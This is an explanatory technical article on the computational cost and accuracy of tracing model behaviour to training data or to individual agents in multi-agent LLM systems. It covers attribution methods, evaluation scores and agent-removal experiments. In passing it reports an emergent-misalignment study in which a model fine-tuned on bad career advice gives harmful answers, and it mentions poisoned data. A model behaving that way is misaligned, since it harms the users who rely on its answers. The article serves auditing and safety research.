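# The computational cost of tracing model behaviour to training data and agents

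## What attribution methods compute and what they cost

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. Researchers use it to debug models, find mislabelled or poisoned data, and choose what to train on. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to early work on linear regression, where statisticians studied how far a single outlier could pull a fitted line. It is easy to delete a point and refit the line when there are only a few hundred points, but a large language model has millions of training examples and billions of parameters, and few organisations can afford to train one twice. Most of the research is therefore about approximations, each with its own computational requirements.

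### From a harmful answer to a query

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They then tested it on questions that had nothing to do with careers. Before the fine-tuning, a judge model rated over 95% of its answers acceptable; afterwards, more than 40% were misaligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*. An evaluator who wants to know which examples did most to cause it would get little help from reading them, since they are all bad advice.

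A *training example* here is a user's question together with a bad answer. The *query* is the behaviour the evaluator wants to trace. It can be as narrow as one sentence of output, but if it is a general tendency to give harmful answers, the evaluator must first express it as a number. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions and had a second model score each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment. They weighted each answer by its score minus the average score for that question. Harmful and harmless answers get weights of opposite sign, so whatever they have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

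The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. It is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next token (a word or part of a word). The *gradient* of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that give how fast the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. If the gradients of two texts point in similar directions, a training step that improves the model's prediction of one will tend to improve its prediction of the other. Most of the attribution methods that need less computation use this relationship.

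In notation, let z₁, …, z_N be the training examples, θ the parameters after training on all of them, and θ₋ᵢ the parameters after training on all except zᵢ. Write L(q; θ) for the loss on a query q. The *leave-one-out effect* of example i is

Δᵢ(q) = L(q; θ₋ᵢ) − L(q; θ).

A positive value means the model predicts the query output less well without the example, so the example supported the behaviour. If the query is a score f, such as the rate of harmful answers, the corresponding quantity is f(q; θ) − f(q; θ₋ᵢ). The definition also applies to a system of several AI agents working together, where zᵢ is an agent and Δᵢ is the change in the outcome when the whole system runs again without that agent.

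*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as any function that takes a query and a training set and returns one score per training example, τ₁(q), …, τ_N(q). Retraining methods get these scores by retraining the model on subsets of the training set, while influence functions estimate them from the trained model's gradients.

### Four costs

Four symbols are enough to compare how much computation and storage the methods need. N is the number of training examples, p the number of parameters whose gradients the method uses, Q the number of queries, and D the number of values the method stores for each training example. p can be much smaller than the model's total parameter count. For example, Paulo and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, and took gradients only for the adapter.

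| Cost | Grows with | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the training data | N × p | Once, or again for each new set of queries if the method stores nothing |
| Curvature, without approximation | N × p² to form, p³ to invert, p² to hold | Once per model |
| Storage | N × D | As long as queries may still arrive |
| Work per query, with stored gradients | N × D | For every one of the Q queries |

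Collecting gradients for the training data means running each example forward and backward through the model, which takes nearly as much compute as one epoch of training. For a model that saw its data only once or twice, this can be a good part of the compute used to train it. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) name this in *LoRIF* as a remaining limitation of methods that store gradients.

Curvature matters because the trained parameters depend on a balance among all the examples. If one example is removed, the parameters shift until the remaining examples balance again. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian, the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the compute and memory needed to form, invert and store this matrix, which are listed in the table. When p is seven billion, the matrix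 has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out rather than compute it.

Storage depends on how much the method compresses each gradient. An uncompressed gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model has D = p and takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the 5,900 career-advice examples would need about 83 terabytes. At D = 10,000, the same examples need about 120 megabytes. Compression discards information, and how much this reduces accuracy is one of the main questions about these methods.

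For each query, an attribution method computes the query's gradient and compares it with every training example. Some methods also adjust for curvature. If the training gradients are on disk, the comparison takes N dot products of length D. Otherwise, the method has to compute all N gradients again. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that supports both approaches. It can store the training gradients on disk for use with any later query, or it can process the training data for a fixed set of queries and keep only the scores. The second option needs little disk space and no compression, but any new query requires another full pass over the training data.

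### Three uses

Li and colleagues write the total time of a method as a sum:

C(K) = P + K × L,

where P is the one-time preparation, L the time to answer one batch of queries, and K the number of batches. Suppose one method takes 60 hours to build an index and then 10 minutes per batch, and another takes 5 hours to prepare and 20 hours per batch. For a single batch the second method finishes in 25 hours and the first in just over 60. By the third batch the first is ahead, and by the tenth it has saved almost six days. Neither method is simply the cheaper one.

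In a *single audit*, such as the career-advice case, the evaluator has one behaviour to explain and knows the query beforehand. The evaluator can wait a few days for the result and would not reuse an index, so it makes sense to use the budget for accuracy. Because the query is fixed, one streaming pass over the data is enough, with uncompressed gradients if necessary. Q is close to 1, so P and L matter almost equally.

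*Repeated queries during an evaluation* make L more important. An evaluator whose next query depends on the last result cannot put all the queries into one batch, and cannot wait 20 hours for each answer. A large P is acceptable if many queries share it, but storage becomes the limiting resource. The preparation is also valid for only one checkpoint and one body of data. If the developer fine-tunes the model again during the evaluation, the stored gradients no longer match the model being tested.

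*Run-time use* means attribution or monitoring while the model is answering, within seconds or less. P can still be large, but L must be tiny, and Q now counts every answer the model gives. Two million training examples at a million numbers each, again at two bytes per number, fill 4 terabytes, and a drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second needs over nine minutes to read them once. Spreading the store over the memory of many machines shortens the wait, but the operator pays for those machines all day. The query gradient is another obstacle, because it requires the text of the answer and then a backward pass through the model, which ordinary serving never performs. An index that works well for an evaluation can therefore be useless at run time. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, look to the model's internal activations for scores that take less compute, using directions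 that represent a trait in place of individual test outputs.

### How researchers score accuracy

Speed is worth little if the ranking is wrong, and checking the ranking can cost far more than producing it.

The most literal check is *leave-one-out correlation*. The researcher removes an example, trains again, measures Δᵢ, repeats this for other examples, and correlates the measured effects with the predicted ones. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, use the Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves. They trained 5,000 models for each of two small handwritten-digit classifiers, with N = 5,000. A language model would need far more computation because training is noisy. Two runs on identical data end with different parameters, and the effect of one example among thousands can easily be smaller than that difference. Averaging over runs helps, but by Hammoudeh and Lowd's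 bound, halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

Li and colleagues limited the number of training runs by sampling. From a set of 1,024 text sequences, they chose 50 at random for removal. Under each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, once on the full set and once without each chosen sequence. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order, and were meant to differ only in the missing sequence. Measuring the effects of 50 examples therefore took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs. Li and colleagues then correlated ranks instead of raw values.

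Park and colleagues proposed the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) as a test of prediction on larger changes. The researcher draws m random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training data, often half of it each, and trains a model on every subset. For each subset the attribution method predicts the output on the query by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and actual outputs,

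LDS(q) = ρ( f(q; θ(S_j)), Σ_{i ∈ S_j} τᵢ(q) ), taken over j = 1, …, m,

averaged over many queries. Here θ(S_j) stands for the parameters after training on S_j, f is an output such as the negative loss, and a positive score τᵢ means that the example raises f. A value of 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its order bore no relation to the true one.

LDS is based on the assumption that the effects of individual examples add up. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects, so even a perfect list of leave-one-out effects may not reach an LDS of 1. LDS is also computed over the whole ranking, whereas an evaluator may read only the top ten examples.

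Repeated subset training requires 100 to 500 trained models, according to Park and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2 small on each of 100 half-size subsets, which takes roughly as much computation as 250 full training runs. The same models can be reused for every query and every attribution method, so Deng and colleagues publish theirs. The total computation still scales with that of one training run. Li and colleagues call repeated subset training infeasible for the two large models they study, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, though they attribute only to fine-tuning data. It is even less feasible for pretraining. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of text, and they point out that such training takes a lot of computation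 to do even once.

Chang and colleagues introduced the *tail-patch score*, which measures how much the probability of the query output rises after the finished model takes one more training step on an example that the attribution method ranked highly. They average this over the top ten examples for each query, which requires ten training steps per query and no retraining. Li and colleagues put all the top examples into a single step, 8 for one model and 48 for the other, with learning rates they tuned by hand, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

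The score measures the effect of adding an example at the end of training, which differs from the effect of training without it from the start. It also favours gradient methods, because a small step of plain gradient descent on the example lowers the query's loss by approximately the step size times the dot product of the example's and the query's loss gradients, which is close to what those methods compute.

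*Recall of known source documents* avoids retraining by testing attribution on facts whose source documents are already known. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that no other text could have taught the model those facts. If k documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the k highest-ranked documents. The test requires fine-tuning three models for each version of the dataset.

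With real text, the right answer is less certain. Chang and colleagues used facts linked to the Wikipedia sentences that state them, an average of 2.5 per fact out of 19.6 million sentences. They measured how often such a sentence appeared in the top ten (recall@10) and averaged one divided by the rank of the first such sentence (mean reciprocal rank). A sentence that states a fact did not always cause the model's answer, so a method that finds the true cause can score poorly on both measures.

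Recall can't be tested this way on the career-advice model, because all 5,900 examples are bad advice and there is no short list of true sources. Paulo and colleagues instead used a *removal test*. They dropped the share of the data that the method ranked highest, fine-tuned again, and checked whether harmful answers became rarer than after dropping the same share at random. The random comparison matters because less data also means fewer training steps. They ran 12 seeds for each filter. At 16 examples per step, one run on the full set takes about 370 steps, so a dozen runs are feasible on a model with seven billion parameters. Computing an LDS from 500 runs, each on half the data, would take over 90,000 steps on the same model. That is still conceivable for an adapter and a few thousand examples, but infeasible for pretraining.

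## Retraining with training data left out

The most direct way to learn how a training example affected a model is to train the model again without it. Testing N examples this way takes N extra runs. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on 232,600 examples, and each run takes one hour on one GPU. Testing every example would take 232,600 GPU-hours, or about 26.5 years on a single GPU. With 1,000 GPUs it would take about ten days, but only because each run is assumed to take just an hour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call one retraining per example infeasible at the scale of large language models.

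Almost all of this work is done only once. After retraining, the evaluator can test a new query by running each model on it, which takes only forward passes, and comparing the output with the original model's. However, the developer has to either keep 232,600 sets of weights or choose the queries before the retraining runs begin.

### The noise in a single removal

Changing the random seed can alter the output more than leaving out one example does, so a researcher has to average over many runs with the example and many without it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates that for an image classifier, where the output is the probability of a correct answer, measuring one example's effect with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs. Measuring the effects of all N examples therefore takes on the order of N/σ² runs. At σ = 0.1, the developer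 would need about 23 million runs instead of 232,600, which would take about 2,650 years on one GPU. Even then, if an example raised the probability by five percentage points, its effect would be too small to distinguish from the error.

Larger datasets make the problem worse. If the effect of a typical example is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, doubling the dataset halves the effect and quadruples the runs needed to detect it. There are also twice as many examples to test, so the total number of runs rises eightfold, and each run takes longer.

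Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, conclude that the leave-one-out effect may be ill-defined for datasets with billions of examples, because removing one example is unlikely to change the model by a statistically significant amount. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, disagree and describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, removed single examples, and compared the retrained models' outputs with the predictions of a gradient-based method. The correlation was close to zero across individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of random seeds. The result did not depend on pairing the runs, which Li and colleagues had done with GPT-2 small, because they chose the seeds for the full and reduced datasets independently.

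The experiment shows that noise can hide a real effect. But the concrete network trains in 580 steps, and retraining a large language model hundreds of times per example would take too much compute. For such models, it makes little practical difference whether the effect is ill-defined or just too small to measure.

An average over runs can also hide part of a training example's effect. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average output only modestly but made the outputs vary much more from run to run. They also ranked random subsets of the concrete data by their effect on the average output and, separately, on the output's variance. Only 8% of the subsets in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. If a harmful behaviour appears in only a few runs, an evaluator may need to know which training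 data affect the variance.

### Sharing runs between examples

Feldman and Zhang reduced the number of runs by leaving out many examples at once. They drew random subsets that each contained 70% of the training data and trained one model on each. Any given example is then present in about 70% of the runs and absent from the rest, and its *subsampled influence* on a query q is

τᵢ(q) = (average output on q over runs with zᵢ) − (average output on q over runs without zᵢ).

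Every run contributes to the estimate for every example, so the number of runs needed depends on the desired precision rather than on N. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images, and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. By their error bound, the typical error is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 runs and 0.05 with 2,000. This was precise enough to detect the effects they were looking for, which changed the probability of a correct answer by at least 0.15. Most effects in a large dataset are small, and measuring them would take more runs.

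Feldman and Zhang's tests supported the estimates. Each of two separate sets of 2,000 runs on CIFAR-100 produced over 1,000 strongly linked pairs of training and test images, and about 82% of the pairs in each set also appeared in the other. They then removed all the training images in such pairs and retrained 100 times. Accuracy on the linked test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy.

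The researchers also tried to save computation by training the network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. With full retraining, they found 18,099 training images that the network classified correctly mainly because it had memorised them. Retraining only the last layer was 720 times faster, but they found only 38 such images this way, because the earlier layers had already learned from every image, including those the researchers meant to leave out.

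Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, use the same kind of runs but fit a predictor to them. A *datamodel* is a simple function that takes a list of the examples in a training subset and predicts the output of a model trained on that subset. Ilyas and colleagues use a linear function,

f(q; θ(S′)) ≈ w₀ + Σ_{i ∈ S′} wᵢ,

where the weight wᵢ is the score of example i. They train models on m random subsets S₁, …, S_m and choose the weights that minimise

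(1/m) Σⱼ ( w₀ + Σ_{i ∈ Sⱼ} wᵢ − f(q; θ(Sⱼ)) )² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The last term pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one output depends on a small part of the data. This greatly reduces the number of models that must be trained. Without the term, weights fitted to 300,000 trained models gave worse predictions than weights fitted to 10,000 models with the best value of λ.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained those 300,000 models on random halves of the data. Each model took 17 seconds on an A100 GPU, so a machine with eight of these GPUs could train 40,000 a day and the whole set in about a week. The same models can be used for every test image. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with actual outputs averaged over 100 models per subset. When Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images rather than random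 ones, predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.96. For a fifth of the test images they examined, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 particular training images would cause a wrong answer.

Datamodels are very accurate when a training run takes seconds. But they describe what the training procedure tends to produce, and an evaluator usually has to explain one particular model. If that model's behaviour is due to an unlucky random seed, averaging over retrained models will remove the effect the evaluator wants to understand.

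### Why redundant examples look harmless

Suppose a dataset contains ten near-identical examples, and a model shows some behaviour whenever its training data includes at least one of them. Removing any one changes nothing because nine remain, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though removing all ten would end the behaviour. The career-advice data is an extreme case, since removing one piece of bad advice leaves 5,899 others.

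If any one of ten similar training examples is enough to produce a behaviour, including one makes a difference only when the other nine are missing. In a random subset containing a share α of the data, the other nine are all missing with a probability of about (1 − α)⁹. This is 1 in 50,000 at α = 70%, 1 in 512 at 50% and 39% at 10%, so training on subsets reveals such examples only if the subsets are small. Ilyas and colleagues observed this with real images. For one test picture, datamodels built from 10% subsets identified a set of near-duplicates in the training data that datamodels built from 50% subsets missed.

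When a model's prediction on an unusual image depends on a few particular training images, Ilyas and colleagues expect small subsets to spread the credit over a large group and hide those few. They found no single best value of α, the fraction of the training data in each subset, and trained separate sets of models for several values, including 1.5 million models on subsets containing 10% of the data.

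Redundancy is common in ordinary data. Feldman and Zhang removed a random 32% of the ImageNet training images, and accuracy fell by only about 2.6 percentage points. In MNIST, where the digits of each class look much alike, they found 35 strongly linked pairs, compared with 1,015 in CIFAR-100. A low score for a single example is therefore weak evidence that the model would behave the same without examples of that kind.

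### Data Shapley

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit among redundant examples by averaging over subsets of every size. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data in 2019 under the name *Data Shapley*. Let D be the full training set and v(S) the output of a model trained on the subset S. The Shapley value of example i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{zᵢ}} [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {zᵢ}) − v(S) ].

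The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before zᵢ. The second is the marginal effect of adding zᵢ to S. With the ten duplicates, whichever comes first in an order produces the behaviour and gets all the credit. Each comes first in a tenth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/10. The values of all the examples always add up to v(D) − v(∅), the difference between training on everything and training on nothing.

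When the subsets contain half the data, Feldman and Zhang's subsampled influence is close to the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value as they remark. The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally, and most subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it, so small subsets have little effect. Each of the ten duplicates has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, far below its Shapley value.

Shapley values divide credit among training examples, but they don't predict the effect of deleting one. If ten duplicates each have a value of 1/10, a developer who deletes one of them will see no change.

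The exact Shapley formula needs a trained model for each of the 2ᴺ subsets of N examples, which is over a billion models for 30 examples. Researchers can instead sample random orders and train a new model each time they add an example, which takes N runs per order. They can also treat groups of examples as the contributors, so that ten groups need 1,024 runs for the exact calculation. The exact calculation is also practical for a small team of AI agents, since there are few contributors. In-Run Data Shapley, a later method, avoids retraining by estimating contributions during a single training run.

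### Counting the runs

The table shows the compute each method would need for the developer's 232,600 examples, if a training run takes one GPU-hour on the full dataset and proportionally less on part of it. The run count for subsampled influence comes from Feldman and Zhang, and the one for datamodels comes from Ilyas and colleagues. Both counts were used for image classifiers, and a language model might need more runs.

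| Method | Training runs | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, one run per example | 232,600 | 26.5 years |
| Leave-one-out, 100 runs per example | 23 million | 2,650 years |
| Subsampled influence, 70% subsets | 2,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 4 months |
| Datamodels, half-size subsets | 300,000 | 17 years |
| Data Shapley, 100 random orders | 23 million | 1,330 years |
| Data Shapley, exact, ten groups | 1,024 | 3 weeks |

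Subsampled influence is the only method in the table that scores individual examples within a few months, and it can do so only for examples with large effects.

Park and colleagues compared retraining with cheaper methods in 2023. They measured computing time on one A100 GPU and accuracy by LDS, for two image classifiers (ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet) and one language model (BERT-base, fine-tuned on the QNLI question-answering task). Their charts of running time cover four or five orders of magnitude. Datamodels accurately predicted the effects of removing data but required training thousands of models. Influence functions and other methods that use one or a few models were fast but predicted these effects poorly. TRAK, which compares compressed gradients from a handful of trained models, ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than methods of similar accuracy. The models are tiny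 by current standards, and newer hardware would shorten all the times, but the gap should persist because it comes mainly from the number of models each method has to train.

### Removing whole groups

Retraining takes much less compute when the goal is to measure the effect of a kind of data rather than of individual examples. Ley and colleagues point out that leave-one-out needs only k + 1 models if the researcher divides the data into k groups and removes one at a time. A group also has a larger effect than a single example, so fewer repeats are needed to distinguish its effect from noise.

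Sindlinger and colleagues used this approach on language models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To find out where a model had learned a grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus with every sentence containing the pattern removed. They attributed the pattern to the removed sentences only if the first model preferred the correct sentence and the second did not. This takes two training runs per pattern, regardless of corpus size.

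The researcher must know in advance which groups to test, and the filter must remove each group thoroughly. If it misses some relevant examples, those may be enough to teach the model the behaviour. Removing the group will then appear to have no effect, just as removing one copy of a duplicated example does. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also learn a pattern indirectly from related text, in which case no filter can completely isolate the source.

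### Small models in place of large ones

Another way to save computation is to retrain only a smaller *proxy model* and assume that the large model would respond to the data in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption on language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten different training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four assembled by selection algorithms. They checked whether the training sets that gave the small models a low loss did the same for the largest.

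Models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute to train than the largest model, closely tracked its losses on most of the six test sets. Small models were informative even on some tasks where their answers were no better than random guesses. Models trained with 370 times less compute than the largest still tracked its losses well on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

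A 175-fold saving would cut the developer's 26 and a half years to about eight weeks. However, Khaddaj and colleagues compared entire training sets, which differ from each other far more than a dataset differs from a copy with one example removed. Ten training sets are also a small sample for a correlation. Training a smaller model is still random, so at 100 runs per example the eight weeks would become 15 years.

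Khaddaj and colleagues tested proxies on individual examples, but they used image classifiers, and TRAK scores in place of retraining. On ImageNet, scores from the largest model predicted its behaviour with an LDS of 0.21, and scores from proxies up to 1,000 times smaller reached at least 0.19. The proxies lost little accuracy, but the largest model's scores were not very accurate either. They caution that proxies might do less well with a more accurate attribution method.

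Small proxy models are also harder to use when they lack the behaviour being traced. Khaddaj and colleagues measured loss, which can be computed for any language model on any text. The score for harmful advice depends on a judge reading the model's answers, and a model with 57 million parameters may not write answers coherent enough to judge. The evaluator would have to measure loss on a fixed set of harmful answers instead, and check that this loss tracks the behaviour in the large model.

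## Removing agents from a multi-agent system

A multi-agent system divides a task among several language models, or several copies of one model with different instructions and tools. One agent may write code while another tests it, and an *orchestrator* may hand out the work and assemble the answer. If the system produces something harmful, an evaluator will want to know which agent was responsible. The leave-one-out effect is easier to measure for an agent than for training data, because the evaluator only has to rerun the task without that agent instead of retraining a model.

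With n agents, leave-one-out requires testing n + 1 sets of agents, which are the full team and each team with one member missing. The exact Shapley value requires testing all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. For ten agents, that is 11 sets for leave-one-out and 1,023 for the Shapley value. Results vary between tasks and runs, so each set has to attempt many tasks. At ten cents per attempt and 100 tasks, leave-one-out would cost $110 and the Shapley value $10,230. With twenty agents, the Shapley value would cost over $10 million.

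Retrained models can answer any later query with a few forward passes, but a set of agents must be run from scratch on every new task. Further evaluation takes little compute only when it applies a new measure to old tasks, because an evaluator who kept the transcripts can score them again, for instance for safety instead of accuracy.

### Three agents with the same answer

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that redundant agents cause the same problem as duplicated training examples. In one example, three agents each give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, and any team that includes at least one of them scores 14. Removing one agent leaves the score at 14, so each agent's leave-one-out effect is 0.

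Each agent comes first in a third of the possible orders and earns all 14 points in those orders, so its Shapley value is 14/3. An operator who wants to save money by switching off one agent should use the zeros obtained by removing each agent alone. But if the shared answer is harmful, those zeros would suggest that no agent was responsible for it.

### What it costs to run the teams

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, computed both measures for teams of four or five specialised agents on four sets of tasks. PlanCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft. WorkBench contains office tasks such as scheduling meetings and sending email, BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. Lu and colleagues had the agents work independently, share findings with each other, report to an additional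 agent acting as orchestrator, or both share findings and report to an orchestrator. In the main experiments, all agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and each set of agents attempted 100 tasks three times.

The table gives the total cost of one of the three runs across all four ways of organising the team. The last column gives the cost when a judge model estimates the effect of removing an agent, with no smaller team being run.

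| Tasks | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Leave-one-out, estimated by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 80.9M tokens, $213.40 | 267.2M tokens, $704.58 | 10.8M tokens, $3.24 |
| WorkBench | 22.5M tokens, $44.14 | 73.5M tokens, $144.70 | 4.9M tokens, $2.03 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 709.8M tokens, $1,857.24 | 1,580M tokens, $4,164.96 | 16.7M tokens, $4.66 |
| LiveCodeBench | 165.1M tokens, $624.98 | 357.6M tokens, $1,353.59 | 16.1M tokens, $5.15 |

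The kind of task can affect the amount of compute needed more than the choice of measure does. Leave-one-out on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents read many documents, takes more than twice as much compute as the Shapley value on PlanCraft.

In these experiments, the Shapley value needs four to seven times as many sets of agents as leave-one-out, but only two to three times as many tokens. Most of the additional sets are small teams, which use fewer. When Lu and colleagues swapped an agent's model instead of removing the agent, every team stayed at full size, and the Shapley value on PlanCraft used almost nine times as many tokens as leave-one-out.

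### Four meanings of removal

Lu and colleagues compare four ways of "removing" an agent, which answer different questions:

- *Ablation* takes the agent out of the system. If the team cannot work without it, as is often true of an orchestrator, the score can fall to zero. The result mixes the agent's contribution to the answer with its role in keeping the system running.
- *Introspective removal* leaves the system alone and relies on the judge's estimate.
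- *Model replacement* keeps the agent's role, instructions and tools but runs it on another model, in this case the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. It measures how much the team depends on the original model in that role.
- *Prompt optimisation* gives the agent better instructions, which an automated procedure has written beforehand. It measures how much the agent could improve.

The choice of intervention changes which agents look important. In every team with an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator reduced task success the most, by 16 to 34 percentage points as measured by Shapley value. Putting another model in the same role changed success by between −4 and +3 points. In the programming teams, only the Coder could edit the program. In those without an orchestrator, removing the Coder lowered success by 62 to 64 points, while giving it better instructions raised success by only 2 or 3 points.

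The choice of ranking method matters when a developer uses the ranking to decide what to change. Lu and colleagues used several rankings to choose one agent whose prompt they would improve. Average success across the task sets was 44.2% when they chose by ablation Shapley values, 48.0% when they chose by the leave-one-out effect of the new prompt, and 49.1% when they chose by the Shapley value of the new prompt. Testing the new prompt instead of ablating agents raised success more than replacing leave-one-out with the Shapley value did, and leave-one-out used 79% fewer tokens.

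Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings often agreed. Their average rank correlation was 0.82 under ablation and between 0.6 and 0.7 under model replacement. Two variants of the Shapley value, which account for groups of agents or for who communicates with whom, mostly gave similar rankings to the ordinary one and saved little or no computation. Under ablation, leave-one-out and Shapley agreed least on WorkBench, where two agents had identical roles. In WorkBench teams that shared findings without an orchestrator, the correlation was only 0.10. Leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, much as in the example with three identical answers.

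Even so, leave-one-out was nearly as good as the Shapley value at showing which agents to change. Lu and colleagues changed the agents one after another in the order of each ranking and averaged the success rate over all the steps. The average was typically 0.38, and leave-one-out scored 0.004 lower than the Shapley value. The scores are close partly because every sequence of changes starts with the original team and ends with all the agents changed.

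The ranking of agents also depends on the behaviour being measured. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a simulated team of doctors and reviewers, by replacing the model behind one agent at a time. The ranking for diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking for medical ethics. Replacing the specialist's model raised the ethics score by 6 points and slightly lowered accuracy. Replacing the models behind three agents together raised the ethics score by 4 points and left accuracy unchanged, whereas removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The accuracy test had only 100 questions, so a one-point change is a single question. Even so, the audit shows why an evaluator looking for the source of harmful behaviour can't rely on a ranking by task success.

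### What the three-dollar estimate measures

Judged leave-one-out, which costs $3.24 on PlanCraft, uses a language model to predict whether the team would still have succeeded without the agent.

On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the judges predicted success when the team failed. Lu and colleagues also compared predicted and actual success rates across all possible teams using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than guessing the average every time. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, R² was negative for all four ways of organising the team. With GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, R² was 0.38 and 0.78 for teams without an orchestrator but far below zero for teams with one.

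A judge can overestimate every team and still put them in roughly the right order. When agents reported to an orchestrator and did not talk to each other, the rank correlation on PlanCraft was between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the judge. When they also talked to each other, it was close to zero. Repeated real runs had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another, so noise in the runs explains only part of the gap. Asking the judge several times, giving it a detailed rubric or having it revise its answer did not reliably help.

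The judges did well on programming teams whose members worked independently, with an R² of 0.79 to 0.96. They recognised that a team without the Coder cannot submit a program. The estimate seems most reliable when the agents' roles make the dependence obvious, and in those cases an evaluator has little need for an attribution method.

### Credit from a single transcript

Jiang and colleagues also use a language model instead of repeated runs, but they ask it where each part of the answer came from, which is easier to determine than what would have happened without an agent. Their method, SLIC, uses one transcript and a scoring rubric, which is a list of weighted points.

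For every rubric point that the final answer satisfies, the language model traces the supporting statements back through the transcript to the agents that made them. SLIC uses these traces to write a logical formula for the sets of agents that were enough to produce the point. It then removes superfluous conditions. For example, if B alone is enough, "(A and B) or B" becomes "B". The formula gives a score for every possible team, so SLIC can calculate the Shapley values without further runs.

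In a worked example from the paper, a medical team earns 10 points for a diagnosis and 20 for a prescription. Agents A and B can reach the diagnosis together, or C can reach it alone. If the three join in random order, C completes the diagnosis unless A and B have both joined before it, which happens in a third of the orders. C therefore gets two thirds of the 10 points, and A and B get a sixth each. The prescription needs A, B and D, who share its 20 points equally. In total, A and B get 8.33 points each, and C and D get 6.67 each. For the three identical answers, the formula is "A or B or C", and each agent gets 14/3.

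Jiang and colleagues tested SLIC on 50 medical questions from HealthBench. With three agents, SLIC took an average of 13.7 model calls per question, compared with 54.8 for leave-one-out and 95.9 for exact Shapley values, which require scoring all seven sets of agents. SLIC therefore used 85.7% fewer calls than exact Shapley values. With four agents, it took 13.8 calls against 207.0, or 93.3% fewer. These savings follow from the number of sets, since SLIC needs one pass instead of seven for three agents or fifteen for four.

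SLIC was also more accurate than leave-one-out. Its rankings were compared with the exact ones using Kendall correlation, which compares the order of every pair in two rankings. With three agents, SLIC's correlation was 0.814, against 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a judge that assigned credit directly. With four agents, SLIC's correlation fell to 0.665, which was still the highest of the three methods.

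The conditions favoured the method because the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers afterwards. Jiang and colleagues prove that SLIC's values equal ordinary Shapley values when each team's score depends only on who is in it and the transcript shows everything relevant. If agents respond to one another, a transcript shows what each one contributed but not what the others would have done without that agent. The comparison also left out rubric points on which the scoring model contradicted itself over three repetitions. In a sample of 15 questions, 22% of the points had such a contradiction for at least one set of agents.

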